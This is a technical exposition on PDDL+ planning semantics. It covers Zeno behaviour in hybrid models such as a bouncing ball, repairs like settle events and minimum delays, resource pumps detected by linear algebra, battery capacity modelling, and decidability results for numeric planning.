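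Fox and Long write that continuous change in PDDL+ has "only a finite number of segments within any finite interval". The ball is a counterexample, since each flight is a separate segment and infinitely many fit into 3 seconds. Their explanation concerns processes that switch on and off between events, so they may mean only the intervals between events, but the claim is false there too. Johansson gives an example based on sin(1/x), which crosses zero infinitely often as x rises from −1 to 0. PDDL+ has no sine function, but processes can generate one. If x rises at rate 1 from −1, y changes at rate −z/x² from 0, and z changes at rate y/x² from 1, then y equals sin(1/x + 1). A process that runs only while y is at least 0 then starts and stops infinitely often within one time unit, without any event.

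Elsewhere in the same paper, Fox and Long acknowledge that events can occur arbitrarily close together, and point out that PDDL2.1 actions cannot always simulate such events under ε-separation. With ε = 0.01, a plan that simulates the ball with one action per bounce fails at the ninth bounce.

### The state at the limit

One could extend the definition by calculating where the infinite sequence of events leads and continuing from there. Howey and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the states after successive events converge, so the outcome is well defined. Every number approaches a limit, and every fact eventually stops changing, since a fact has only two possible values. The ball is an example, because its height and velocity both approach 0.

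In the other case, the states do not converge. Suppose each impact also toggles an indicator light, which is off at first. The light is on after odd-numbered impacts and off after even-numbered ones, so nothing determines whether it is on at time 3. A fluent that counts impacts has no limit either, because it grows without bound. Howey and colleagues note that a plan can still have a definite result if it sets such values again before anything reads them. For example, it could switch the light off at 3.5 and use it from then on.

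Johansson gives two conditions that each make the numbers converge if the continuous change is smooth enough. If jumps switch the mode but leave all numbers unchanged, the numbers approach a single point. If every jump shrinks differences between states by at least a fixed factor and leaves the all-zero state unchanged, the numbers approach zero. The ball meets the second condition because its height is 0 at each impact and its speed halves.

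Even if the limit state is known, time cannot pass beyond it unless the model has a new rule for a ball lying on the floor. At height 0 and velocity 0, `bounce` is not due, because it requires a negative velocity. But after any delay, however short, gravity would have pulled the ball below the floor and the event would be overdue. If the event also applied at velocity 0, as in the textbook version of the model, it would set the velocity to −0.5 × 0 = 0 and repeat forever at that instant.

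### What VAL does with the ball

Howey and colleagues did not give VAL any special handling for infinite sequences of events. They warn that it may fail unpredictably or never stop, and advise modellers to avoid such sequences, which they expect will be easy. If a sequence converges, a validator could calculate its limit, but it would also have to account for everything the events caused along the way. Howey and colleagues consider this very difficult in general and of little practical value.

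They do not describe the failure in detail, but other rules in VAL suggest what can go wrong. VAL checks the goal after the last event that follows the last action. The ball has no last event, so VAL has no point at which to check the goal, even if the plan's only action is at time 2.

Rounding can also cause errors. Just below 3, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a program that stores times in this form would record every impact from the 54th on as happening at exactly 3. Because VAL does not let an event repeat at one time point, it might then skip a bounce and let the ball fall through the floor.

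Howey and colleagues also discuss whether events closer together than VAL's tolerance of 0.01 should count as simultaneous. If they did, the ninth impact would conflict with the eighth, since each reads and changes the velocity, and the plan would be invalid. VAL instead calculates event times as precisely as it can and checks for conflicts only between events at the same calculated time.

### An event with no first moment

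The translation from PDDL2.1 to PDDL+ by Micheli and colleagues has a different problem with continuous time. The event that clears its flags for conflicting actions depends on a clock, called `gc`, which rises at rate 1 and which the event resets:

```
(:event new-time
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (> (gc) 0)
 :effect (and (assign (gc) 0) ...))
```

The dots stand for the effects that clear the flags. If time advances in steps of 0.01, the clock reads 0.01 at the beginning of each step and the event resets it to 0, so the event happens 100 times in one time unit.

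In dense time, the event has no first moment at which it can occur. It is not due when the clock reads 0, and at any later time, such as 0.001, it was already due earlier, at 0.0005. Micheli and colleagues describe this as Zeno behaviour, with infinitely many events in a finite time, and therefore use discrete time. In Fox and Long's automaton, however, the first event never occurs because no time can pass, as in the model with an event at speeds strictly greater than 100. The ball, by contrast, behaves sensibly for 3 seconds.

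Micheli and colleagues add that their construction also works under ε-separation, because time is then essentially discrete. This requires the separation to apply to events too, whereas Howey and colleagues apply it only to actions.

A version for dense time could omit the event. Each action would reset a clock for every fluent it reads or changes, and a conflicting action would require that clock to be above zero. A strict inequality is harmless in an action's condition, because the planner chooses when the action happens. Gigante and Montanari's timed automaton uses such clock tests to separate conflicting actions.

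### Zeno-like reasoning

A missing first moment also causes problems for programs that reason about events. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* gives the example of a bank account that holds 10,000. The owner withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20, leaving 500. The bank charges a single fee of 10 if the balance is below 1,000.

In the Event Calculus, the effect of an event holds only at times after the event. The balance is therefore 500 at every time after 20 but not at 20 itself. The fee is due at the first moment after 20, but there is no such moment. A program that reasons backwards tries a fee at some time after 20, but must then rule out an earlier fee, so it tries an earlier time, and repeats this forever. The paper calls this *Zeno-like* because the program examines infinitely many possible events although only one should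 occur.

It offers two repairs. The bank can charge the fee a millionth of a time unit after the withdrawal, or at the same moment, with one combined effect that takes the balance to 490. PDDL+ does not have this problem because a withdrawal takes effect at time 20 itself, so an event for the fee can follow at the same instant. This does not help with the clock, whose value rises continuously from 0.

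The paper also adds a detector to s(CASP), the reasoning program it uses. The detector stops s(CASP) when the program evaluates the same event at ever earlier times within one interval, with no minimum gap between them. It catches the bank fee but misses the ball, whose impacts are separated by definite but ever shorter gaps.

### Two tanks that cannot stay full

Zeno behaviour can also hide a fault in a controller. In another of Johansson's examples, two tanks lose water at 2 and 3 units per second, and a single pipe supplies 4 units per second to one tank at a time. Both tanks start at level 2. The controller has to keep them at level 1 or above, so it moves the pipe to a tank as soon as that tank drops to 1.

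Together the tanks lose 1 unit per second, and they hold 2 units more than they need. After 2 seconds, at least one of them must therefore drop below 1. In the model, however, the pipe moves back and forth faster and faster, switching infinitely many times before time 2, so no run reaches the moment when the controller fails. A safety check for whether a tank ever falls below 1 finds no violation, although real tanks would run dry.

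Heymann, Lin and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of Zeno behaviors in a class of hybrid systems*, identify this kind of controller, which switches faster and faster to try to maintain a condition that cannot be maintained, as a typical cause. They call a system *strongly Zeno* if all its runs are Zeno and *weakly Zeno* if only some are. The tanks are strongly Zeno, but if the planner can close an outlet, only some runs are Zeno and a search for plans may still succeed.

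### Detecting Zeno models in advance

Johansson shows that a hybrid automaton can be Zeno only if its diagram of modes and jumps contains a cycle. This condition rules out Zeno behaviour in few useful models, since the ball, the tanks and every thermostat have such a cycle. Comparing the states at which jumps occur is more useful. In the thermostat with two thresholds, switching the heater does not change the temperature, so in a Zeno run the temperature would have to approach a single value. But it alternates between 21 and 19 degrees at successive switches, so the thermostat cannot be Zeno. This argument fails for a thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees.

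To prove that a model is Zeno, one can look for a quantity that decreases at a constant rate between events and that each event refills by a smaller amount than the last. *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) states such a condition and applies it to the ball. The quantity is the time left until the next impact, which decreases by 1 second every second. Each impact resets it to half its previous starting value. The refills add up to a finite total, so infinitely many impacts occur in a finite time.

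*Using SOS for Analysis of Zeno Stability in Hybrid systems* (2014) reports an automatic search for such quantities among polynomials, which found one of degree 6 for a nonlinear model of the ball. Heymann and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions, but only for systems with constant or bounded rates and some generalisations. In *Beyond Zeno* (2006), Zheng, Lee and Ames saw no prospect of a general theory for more complicated behaviour.

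Timed automata are easier to check for Zeno behaviour because their clocks all run at the same speed. If each trip round a loop resets some clock and requires that clock to reach at least 1, every trip takes at least one time unit, so the loop cannot produce a Zeno run. Gómez and Bowman published a detection method for timed automata in 2007, and Rinast and Schupp published one for the verification tool UPPAAL in 2012. Herbreteau and Srivathsan describe an obstacle to detection in their 2013 paper *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect*. These methods do not apply directly to the ball, because a timed automaton cannot store a speed that halves at each impact.

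Fox and Long describe two restricted versions of PDDL+ for which a program can always decide whether a plan exists. In both, an event can only lead to an error state from which nothing further happens. A run contains at most one event, so the world's events cannot be Zeno. Modellers therefore cannot use either version to describe a bouncing ball or a thermostat that switches itself.

### A minimum delay between events

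Zhang et al. (2001), in *Zeno hybrid systems*, observe that physical systems do not show Zeno behaviour, which comes from the abstraction in a model. A real bounce takes time, and a real pipe cannot move infinitely fast. Putting a minimum delay back into the model seems a natural repair, though the result depends on how the modeller does it.

Suppose `bounce` cannot occur within 0.01 seconds of the previous bounce. The first eight impacts stay the same. The ninth is due 0.0078 seconds after the eighth but has to wait until 0.01 seconds, when the ball is already 0.1 millimetres below the floor. The event then reverses the velocity, but the ball is too slow to rise back above the floor. From then on, the event occurs every 0.01 seconds and the ball sinks at about 1.7 centimetres per second. A delay of 0.001 seconds reduces the sinking speed to 1.7 millimetres per second but does not stop it.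 *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* reports the same kind of failure, in which the ball falls through the floor when each flight has a minimum duration.

The delay works if the ball spends it on the floor. Suppose each impact becomes a contact phase of 0.01 seconds, during which the height is 0, and the ball then leaves at half its impact speed. The third impact comes at 2.52 instead of 2.5, and by time 4 there have been 101 impacts. The ball keeps making tiny bounces, about 100 per second, but time can pass. In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues (1999) similarly add modes to the controller of a mobile robot whose switching between behaviours could be Zeno.

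Zheng and colleagues object that a minimum delay undoes the simplification of treating events as instantaneous, and that the resulting models can be slow to simulate. Different delays can also lead to different behaviour after the Zeno time, although the real system usually behaves in only one way.

Fixed time steps, which make Micheli and colleagues' clock work, also impose a minimum delay. With steps of 0.01 seconds and their rule for updating numbers, the first impact comes at 1.01 seconds, when the ball is 5 centimetres below the floor. After about 3 seconds, the ball keeps bouncing within a millimetre or so of the floor and does not sink.

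### Bringing the ball to rest

A modeller can instead end the bouncing when it becomes too small to matter. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) justifies this by noting that, as far as any measurement can show, a real ball comes to rest after finitely many bounces. In PDDL+, this requires `bounce` to apply only at downward speeds of at least 0.1 m/s, and a second event for slower impacts:

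```
(:event settle
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (moving) (<= (height) 0)
                    (<= (velocity) 0) (> (velocity) -0.1))
 :effect (and (not (moving)) (assign (velocity) 0)))
```

The event removes the fact `moving`, which stops the process and prevents further bounces. The ball comes to rest at the eighth impact, at 2.984 seconds instead of 3, and the bounces the model leaves out are less than 0.1 millimetres high. The lamp plan is now valid, and an ordinary PDDL+ validator can check it.

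The threshold does affect the indicator light. If every impact toggles the light, including the one at which the ball settles, eight impacts leave it off. With a threshold of 0.05 m/s, the ball settles at the ninth impact and the light stays on. Whether a plan that relies on the light is valid can therefore depend on the threshold, which the modeller chose for convenience.

The Event Calculus paper also suggests subtracting a fixed amount from the speed at each bounce. If the ball loses half its speed plus 0.05 m/s at each impact, it stops at the seventh, at about 2.87 seconds. This needs no separate threshold, but it changes the time of every impact after the first. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), which analyses the ball with a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems, includes a variant in which the ball can stop. It also notes that a ball that keeps none of its speed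 lies flat immediately.

### Continuing from the limit

Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep the infinite sequence and add what happens after it. They regard Zeno behaviour as a sign that a model is incomplete. Their method finds the states that each cycle of jumps leaves unchanged and adds a new mode for them. For the ball, the only such state has height 0 and velocity 0. The new mode is a ball at rest, beginning at exactly 3 seconds.

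The method finds the states automatically, but it doesn't always determine how the system behaves in them. For the tanks, Zheng and colleagues propose that each tank receives half of the water after the Zeno time. With Johansson's numbers, one tank would then stay at level 1 while the other drains at 1 unit per second. Zheng and colleagues present the equal split as one possible scenario, and in general the modeller has to specify the behaviour in these states.

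A program cannot carry out infinitely many bounces before it switches to the new mode, so a simulator still needs an approximation, but a mathematical definition can allow them. *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (2015) adds a counter that increases by 1 whenever a run passes a Zeno time, and demonstrates it with two independent balls. Suppose one ball falls from 5 metres and a second from 20. When the first reaches its Zeno time at 3 seconds, the second is at the top of its first bounce, 5 metres up. Without a continuation, the second ball would never come down. If the run continues, it falls and bounces exactly as the first ball did, and comes to rest at 6 seconds.

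| Version of the ball | Lamp action at time 4 | Ball at time 4 | Impacts by time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | impossible | undefined | undefined |
| At least 0.01 s between bounces | possible | 1.7 cm below the floor and sinking | 109 |
| Each impact lasts 0.01 s | possible | on the floor, with tiny bounces | 101 |
| Time steps of 0.01 s | possible | about a millimetre from the floor, still bouncing | about 40 |
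| Rest below 0.1 m/s | possible | at rest since 2.984 | 8 |
| Continuation from the limit | possible | at rest since 3 | infinitely many |

Every repair makes the lamp plan valid, and all but the first put the ball on or very near the floor. The number of impacts varies between repairs, so no plan should depend on it. A validator could also answer questions about the ball without choosing a repair. *Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System* (Konecny, Taha and colleagues, 2013) calculates bounds that contain a system's behaviour up to and beyond a Zeno point. After the eighth impact, for example, the ball can never rise more than 0.08 millimetres. This bound is enough to confirm that an action requiring a height below 1 centimetre is possible at time 4, but not to determine whether the light is on.

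### Plans that pass through a Zeno point

Howey and colleagues left infinite sequences out of VAL partly because they thought real models would rarely need them. A later result from control theory suggests that planners may benefit from them. Clark and Oprea (2022), in *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems*, study a ball that loses energy at each bounce and has to reach a given state at a given time. If there is enough time, the best strategy is to apply control only near the end, and in some cases the ball goes through a Zeno point before then.

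The goal of a planning problem might be to have the ball 5 metres up at time 10 with as little effort as possible. The sensible plan is to let the ball come to rest and then throw it. Fox and Long's definition rejects this plan because it has an action after time 3. The planner has to catch the ball before then or, if it can't, report that the problem has no solution. With the `settle` event, the sensible plan is valid, and the throw is unaffected by the ball coming to rest early, at 2.984 seconds.

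## Numeric effects that create resources without bound

A cycle of actions can produce more of a resource, such as money, fuel or energy, than it uses. If a plan can repeat the cycle, it can accumulate as much of that resource as the goal requires. Timing rules do not prevent this, because the actions can take place one after another with gaps of any size.

A *resource pump* is a repeatable set of actions whose net effect raises some quantity and lowers none. Each action may look like a fair exchange on its own.

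### A workshop that earns money

A workshop buys logs, saws them into planks and sells the planks. The model has three numeric fluents, and each action requires the stock it uses up.

| Action | Coins | Wood | Planks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buy` | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| `saw` | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| `sell` | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Buying once, sawing once and selling three times costs 2 coins and brings in 3, with no wood or planks left over. A workshop that starts with 2 coins has 3 after five actions and 1,002 after 5,000. If the actions are instantaneous and ε is 0.01 seconds, the workshop earns 20 coins a second.

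Profit in this model is unlimited because the model leaves out the wages, sawing time and finite number of customers that limit a real workshop's profit.

If a log yields only two planks, buying a log, sawing it and selling the planks returns exactly the 2 coins the log cost. The sum coins + 2·wood + planks stays the same whatever the workshop does. Starting with 10 coins and nothing else, the workshop can never own more than 10 coins, 5 logs or 10 planks. The difference between a fixed budget and unlimited money is a single digit in the effect of `saw`, which a modeller could easily overlook in a model with fifty actions.

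### A test for pumps

Linear algebra can find pumps when all effects are constants. Let the matrix N have a row for each quantity and a column for each action:

```
            buy  saw  sell
coins        −2    0    +1
wood         +1   −1     0
planks        0   +3    −1
```

If the vector x lists how often a plan uses each action, the product Nx is the plan's net effect on each quantity. For x = (1, 1, 3) it is (1, 0, 0), the profit of one coin. For every matrix N, exactly one of these statements is true:

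```
pump:    some x ≥ 0 has Nx ≥ 0 and Nx ≠ 0
bound:   some y > 0 has yᵀN ≤ 0
```

Here x ≥ 0 means that no entry of x is negative, and y > 0 means that every entry of y is positive. The vector y assigns a value to one unit of each resource, and the second statement means that no action increases the total value of the stock. In the workshop with two planks per log, a coin and a plank are worth 1 each and a log is worth 2.

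The two statements cannot both be true. If they were, yᵀNx would be at most 0 when calculated as (yᵀN)x, but greater than 0 when calculated as yᵀ(Nx). Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about systems of linear inequalities, implies that one of them must be true.

With three planks per log, no prices work. For `saw` not to add value, a log must be worth at least three planks. For `sell` not to add value, a plank must be worth at least one coin. A log is then worth at least 3 coins, but `buy` supplies one for 2. In larger models, a linear programming solver can look for x or y. If the effects are rational numbers, x can be scaled up to whole numbers of actions.

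The test is a standard result from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling concurrent systems. In a Petri net, *places* hold tokens, and *transitions* remove fixed numbers of tokens from some places and add fixed numbers to others. Here, places represent quantities and transitions represent actions. A net is *structurally bounded* if, for every initial distribution of tokens, the number of tokens in each place has an upper limit. This holds exactly when suitable weights y exist.

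The result carries over to planning only if quantities cannot become negative. In a Petri net, a transition can fire only if the tokens it removes are present, but PDDL allows negative numbers. If the modeller omits the precondition that `buy` requires 2 coins, a workshop that makes two planks from each log can go 2,000 coins into debt and own 1,000 logs. The total value is still 0, but the workshop can acquire unlimited wood.

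### What the test overlooks

The matrix contains only net effects, so a planner may be unable to use a pump that the test finds. For example, a workshop with one coin cannot buy its first log. The order of actions also matters. *An Analysis of the Decidability and Complexity of Numeric Additive Planning* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2024) illustrates this with a company that buys a product for 4 and sells it for 5. To make a profit of 2 from a capital of 8, the company can buy two items and then sell both, or buy and sell them one at a time. With a capital of 7, it must trade one at a time, because one purchase leaves 3 and the next costs 4. With a capital of 3, it cannot trade at all, although the matrix is the same in all these cases.

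To check whether a particular sequence is valid, a program must confirm, for each action, that the starting values plus the effects of all earlier actions satisfy that action's preconditions. The test skips this check, so it can show only that the quantity can grow forever from some starting stock.

Even this holds only if the preconditions are minimum requirements, as in a Petri net. If a battery can charge only while its level is below 70, the charging action still has a positive column, so the test detects a pump even though the level stays bounded. Facts can also prevent repetition, as when an action collects a grant of 100 coins and deletes the fact `grant-available`, so that it works only once. Adding a row for this fact, with −1 in the grant's column, includes the limit in the test.

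Effects that are not constant do not fit into the matrix. Midair refuelling sets the fuel level to the tank's capacity, so with a capacity of 100 it adds 90 units when the tank contains 10 and none when it is full. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues) shows how to replace assignments, multiplication by a constant and integer division with sequences of constant steps. To set y to 3x, for example, the planner sets y to 0, moves x one unit at a time into a buffer, and then moves it back while adding 3 to y for each unit. The test still gives false alarms after this replacement. Moving one unit into the buffer and back adds 3 to y and changes nothing else, so the test reports a pump in every such multiplication, although y is reset to 0 before each new one.

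The modeller also has to choose which quantities to include as rows of the matrix, and only those that are useful to have belong there. For example, a counter for fuel used so far only rises, so the test would report it as a pump even though a higher value is not useful.

### Pumps that do no harm

Many good models let a planner create resources without bound. *A Hybrid LP–RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014) tabulates the numeric effects in Settlers, a domain from the 2002 planning competition about building up housing and transport. Felling timber, quarrying stone and mining ore each add one unit and use up nothing. Smelting one unit of iron takes one ore and two coal, and each coal takes one timber. Once the necessary buildings exist, mining once, felling twice, making coal twice and smelting once therefore produces a unit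 of iron from nothing. A ship needs four units of iron, which take 24 such actions to produce. The planner has to organise this work, so the unlimited supply of ore does not spoil the problem.

Similarly, a rover that gains 10 units of energy an hour from solar charging can charge forever. The sun really does supply the energy, but charging takes time. To include that time in the test, the modeller can add a row for the hours left before a deadline, so a one-hour charge has the column (+10, −1). With weights of 1 for a unit of energy and 10 for an hour, charging leaves the total value unchanged, so the energy is limited. In the workshop, if each log took an hour on a single saw, profit would be limited to one coin an hour.

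The free midair refuelling takes no time, so it remains a pump even when time is penalised. Overlapping copies of the recharge action also remain a pump, because a hundred of them can run in the same ten hours. The row for time is correct only if the actions cannot overlap.

Additive effects can also combine at a single instant, since increases of the same fluent do not conflict. For example, suppose an instantaneous action `top-up` adds 10 units of fuel, takes the filling station as a parameter and has no preconditions. With 50 stations, a vehicle can gain 500 units at one time point. A second round can follow after any delay, even under ε-separation, because `top-up` does not conflict with itself. If the action requires a fuel level of at most 90, it reads the number it changes. Two top-ups then conflict, so they need a gap, and the level cannot exceed 100.

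### Objectives with no best plan

When a problem asks for the plan that maximises some quantity, and a pump can raise that quantity, no best plan exists. If a plan leaves the workshop with k ≥ 2 coins and no wood or planks, adding one more round leaves it with k + 1 coins. A problem with no shortest plan still has nearly shortest ones, but here other plans beat any given plan by arbitrarily large margins.

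In Fox and Long's example with unlimited refuelling, a car must get from Paris to Rome and a truck from Rome to Paris, each starting with 100 units of fuel. The car uses 70 units via Berlin and the truck uses 35, so 95 of the 200 units remain. A planner can raise this total by adding refuelling stops that help neither vehicle reach its destination. A finite reservoir would make the problem well defined, because any fuel added to a tank would have to come out of the reservoir.

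Charging for time helps only if the price is high enough. Suppose that a round of work takes an hour and earns one coin:

```
(:metric maximize (- (coins) (* 0.5 (total-time))))
```

Each additional round raises the score by half a coin, so there is still no best plan. If an hour costs 2 coins, each round lowers the score by one coin, so the best plan stops as soon as the workshop reaches its goal.

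No program can reliably warn modellers when an objective can be improved without limit. Fox and Long point out that finding a set of actions that improves the score without using up anything irreplaceable is at least as hard as planning itself. Since planning with numbers is undecidable, whether a problem has a best plan is also undecidable.

### Charging costs early and crediting gains late

The rover's recharge action followed Fox and Long's advice to subtract what an action consumes at its start and add what it produces at its end, which they call *conservative updating*. The modelled energy level is therefore never higher than the real one. A rover that digs while recharging must have all the energy for digging when it starts digging, although its solar panels would supply some of it during the dig. The modelled and real levels agree once both actions have ended.

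This reasoning assumes that more of a resource is always better. Cushing and Smith point out in *The Perils of Discrete Resource Models* that it fails when a resource has a maximum capacity. A modelled level that never exceeds the real one can safely be compared with a minimum, but a battery also has a maximum, and the real level may exceed that maximum while the modelled level is still below it.

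In one of their examples, a producer and a consumer each move a resource's full capacity, with the producer five times as fast. For instance, a rover has a full battery of 100 units. Digging uses 100 units over 5 hours, and a recharge supplies 100 units in 1 hour. The recharge can start only when the battery level is at most 0, so that its 100 units will fit. The rover starts digging at hour 0 and recharging a moment later.

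| Time | Level in the model | Level in the real battery |
|---|---|---|
| just after both have started | 0 | 100 |
| hour 1 | 100 | 100 |
| hour 3 | 100 | 60 |
| hour 5 | 100 | 20 |

The model subtracts all the energy for digging at once, so the battery appears empty and the recharge can begin. In reality the battery is still full, so it can't store the 80 units from the first hour of charging that digging doesn't use. At the end of the plan, the battery holds 100 units in the model but only 20 in the rover.

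Cushing and Smith work out when it is still correct to compare the model's level with the capacity. The comparison is safe if production and consumption never overlap. It is also safe if each producer checks for enough room at its start, only one producer runs at a time, and production is always slower than any consumption it overlaps with. The example violates the last condition. The comparison is also safe if refilling sets the level to full, as in midair refuelling, and all other actions only consume. However, a refill that takes time then needs a separate lock against consumption, because PDDL's conflict rules apply only to changes at the same instant.

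### What a capacity costs the modeller

The general repair is the second fluent for free storage space that Fox and Long mention. Producing energy uses up space at the start, and consuming energy frees space at the end. For the rover, the recharge becomes:

```
(:durative-action recharge
 :parameters ()
 :duration (= ?duration 1)
 :condition (at start (>= (space) 100))
 :effect (and (at start (decrease (space) 100))
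              (at end (increase (energy) 100))))
```

Digging does the reverse, taking 100 units of energy at its start and returning 100 units of space at its end. The sum of energy and space never exceeds 100, so no plan can overfill the battery. In the matrix, a recharge has the column (+100, −100) and digging has (−100, +100). If energy and space each have weight 1, both columns sum to zero, which proves that there is no pump.

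This also rules out good plans. The real rover could start recharging at hour 4, when 20 units are left, and have a full battery when digging ends at hour 5. In the model, the space becomes available only at hour 5, so the recharge ends just after hour 6.

Sometimes a model allows no plan. Cushing and Smith describe an ageing rover that produces twice its battery's capacity each day and has to dig while charging to avoid damage. If the model treats recharging as a single step of 200 units, it never fits into the 100-unit battery, so there is no plan. If the modeller splits production and consumption into steps of half the capacity, exactly one plan exists. Cushing and Smith suggest passing such a plan to a scheduling program with a more detailed model, which can work out all the times when the digging could safely start.

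Expressing the limit in PDDL2.1 is awkward even without a separate fluent for space. It would be natural to check a capacity immediately after an increase, but an action's `at end` conditions are checked before its `at end` effects apply. The modeller therefore has to require at the end that the current level plus the gain is at most the capacity. Cushing and Smith report that existing planners differ on the details of such conditions when actions coincide, and that many handle them poorly or treat them as `over all` conditions.

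The start check in Fox and Long's recharge action lets a full battery charge again. Adding the capacity limit to the goal does not help, because the rover can drive until the excess is gone. The model becomes correct if the modeller moves the check from the recharge action to every action that consumes energy, and also includes it in the goal. A plan can then overfill the battery, but it can never use the extra energy or reach the goal.

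That repair requires modellers to repeat the capacity in every problem file, which is easy to forget. Cushing and Smith consider it least bad to add a final instantaneous action, `plan-end`, that checks all capacities and adds the fact `done`. Every goal requires `done`, every other action requires it to be false, and every action checks every capacity at its start and end. With 12 actions and 3 capacities, that makes 72 extra conditions. PDDL2.2, a later version of the language, lets modellers define facts in terms of other conditions, which makes such limits much easier to state.

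### Why planning with numbers is undecidable

Capacities make up for some of this work, because without limits on numbers, no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer) reports that Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that this holds even if conditions only compare numbers with zero and effects only add constants.

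His argument uses the register machines that Fox and Long later used for event cascades, but the planner runs the program itself by choosing actions. Each instruction becomes one or two actions. The instruction "if A is 0, go to 4; otherwise subtract 1 from A, go to 3" looks like this:

```
(:action do-2-zero
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (in-2) (= (a) 0))
 :effect (and (not (in-2)) (in-4)))

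(:action do-2-subtract
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (in-2) (> (a) 0))
 :effect (and (not (in-2)) (in-3) (decrease (a) 1)))
```

Only one action is possible in each state, so the planner can only follow the program. If the goal is the fact `halted`, a plan exists exactly when the program halts. Two registers are enough to simulate any computer, so plan existence is undecidable even with two numeric fluents if the number of facts can grow with the program.

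Gnad and colleagues reduced the number of facts by using generalised versions of the Collatz function, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that repeating this function always leads to 1. In the generalised versions, the rule depends on the remainder after division by a fixed number p. John Conway proved that for one of these generalised functions, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers eventually reach 1.

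The planning problem has two numeric fluents, x and a buffer b, and every effect adds or subtracts a constant. One round of the ordinary Collatz function, starting from 5, works as follows:

| Step | x | b |
|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | 0 |
| subtract 2 from x and add 1 to b, as often as possible | 1 | 2 |
| x is 1, so the number was odd: add 2 to x | 3 | 2 |
| add 6 to x for each unit in b | 15 | 0 |
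| add 1 to x | 16 | 0 |

The planner repeats such rounds until x is 1 and b is 0. Besides the two numbers, the problem has a single propositional variable, which records the remainder during a round. This variable can have any finite number of values, so encoding it in ordinary PDDL takes several facts. If it has a few more values, the construction works even when each action changes at most one number. Splitting exchanges like `buy` into separate steps for payment and delivery therefore does not make planning decidable.

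### Problems that a program can still decide

Removing that last variable makes the problem decidable. Helal and Lakemeyer prove this for planning with exactly two numeric fluents and no facts. They classify actions by how each action changes the two numbers. An action that lowers neither is a *repetition*, which is a one-action pump. An action that lowers both is a *co-repetition*. The remaining actions lower one number and raise or keep the other.

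Two actions that trade in opposite directions at different rates can always form a repetition or a co-repetition. If each action occurs as many times as the number of units by which the other changes the second number, the changes to that number cancel. In the trading company, buying changes capital and stock by (−4, +1) and selling changes them by (+5, −1), so one purchase and one sale give (+1, 0), a pump. If the company sold at 3, the result would be (−1, 0). If it sold at 4, the rates would be equal and neither number would change.

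A pump produces infinitely many states in a regular pattern. From a capital of 8 with no stock, the company can reach 8, 9, 10 and so on. The algorithm stores such a series as a starting point and a step. It divides all pairs of numbers into regions in which the same actions are possible, and calculates the series of states through which a plan can leave each region. Helal and Lakemeyer prove that this search always ends, even if the goal is unreachable.

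Other restrictions allow more than two numbers. In *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, Shleyfman, Gnad and Jonsson consider models in which every action that changes a number requires that number to be between two limits. No number can then move more than one step beyond its limits, so only finitely many states are reachable, and the planning problem is decidable and in PSPACE. The problem can be undecidable only if some conditions lack a lower or upper limit, such as "at least 2 coins".

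They also find decidable cases without such limits, based on which variables depend on which. An arrow leads from one variable to another if an action that changes the second also reads or changes the first. If numeric variables have only outgoing arrows, the problem is in PSPACE, and if they have only incoming arrows, it is at least decidable. The workshop fits neither case because buying changes both coins and wood, so each has an arrow to the other.

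Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, in *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS*, allow numbers only in the goal and in effects, and effects may only add, subtract or assign constants. Since no action checks a number, the order of actions matters only for the facts. Helmert's method for this case, which they build on, starts from a plan for the facts and calculates how often to repeat each cycle of actions in it:

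```
final value of v = last value assigned to v
                   + Σ (change of v in cycle c) × (repetitions of c)
```

Solving an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers, either finds suitable numbers of repetitions or shows that none exist. Lauer and colleagues prove that if any plan exists, there is one of at most exponential length in the size of the problem, and that the planning problem is PSPACE-complete. Counting actions, as in the matrix test, loses no information here. But without numeric preconditions, a workshop can sell 1,000 planks before it owns any, because the model constrains quantities only at the end.

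| Numeric fluents with constant increases and decreases | Does a plan exist? | Result reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One, no facts | in PSPACE | Shleyfman and colleagues |
| Two, no facts | decidable | Helal and Lakemeyer |
| Two, one many-valued propositional variable | undecidable | Gnad and colleagues |
| Three, no facts | undecidable | Helal and Lakemeyer |
| Any number, two-sided limits on every change | in PSPACE | Shleyfman and colleagues |
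| Any number, used only in goals | PSPACE-complete | Lauer and colleagues |

### Working out bounds automatically

A program can often find the limits already in the model. Coles and colleagues call an action a *bounded producer* of a fluent if it adds a constant c and requires the fluent to be at most ub − c, where ub is a number the action can then never raise the fluent above. If every action that increases the fluent is a bounded producer, the fluent's upper bound is the larger of its initial value and the highest ub among those actions. Lower bounds work the same way for actions that decrease the fluent.

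Suppose a rover's battery starts at 20. A normal charge adds 30 and requires a level of at most 70, while a quick charge adds 10 and requires at most 95. The first can raise the level to at most 100 and the second to at most 105, so the upper bound is 105. Charging alone never reaches 105, because every level is then a multiple of 10 and charging stops at 100. But if a drive uses 25 units, the level can go from 100 to 75, 85, 95 and then 105. If the battery's real capacity is 100, the bound shows a mistake in the condition for quick charging.

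Kuroiwa, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Extracting and Exploiting Bounds of Numeric Variables for Optimal Linear Numeric Planning*, extend this to effects and conditions that are weighted sums of fluents. Their algorithm starts with infinite bounds. For each action, it calculates the range of values for which the action is possible and the range the action can produce. It combines these ranges to get tighter bounds for all fluents, then repeats the calculation.

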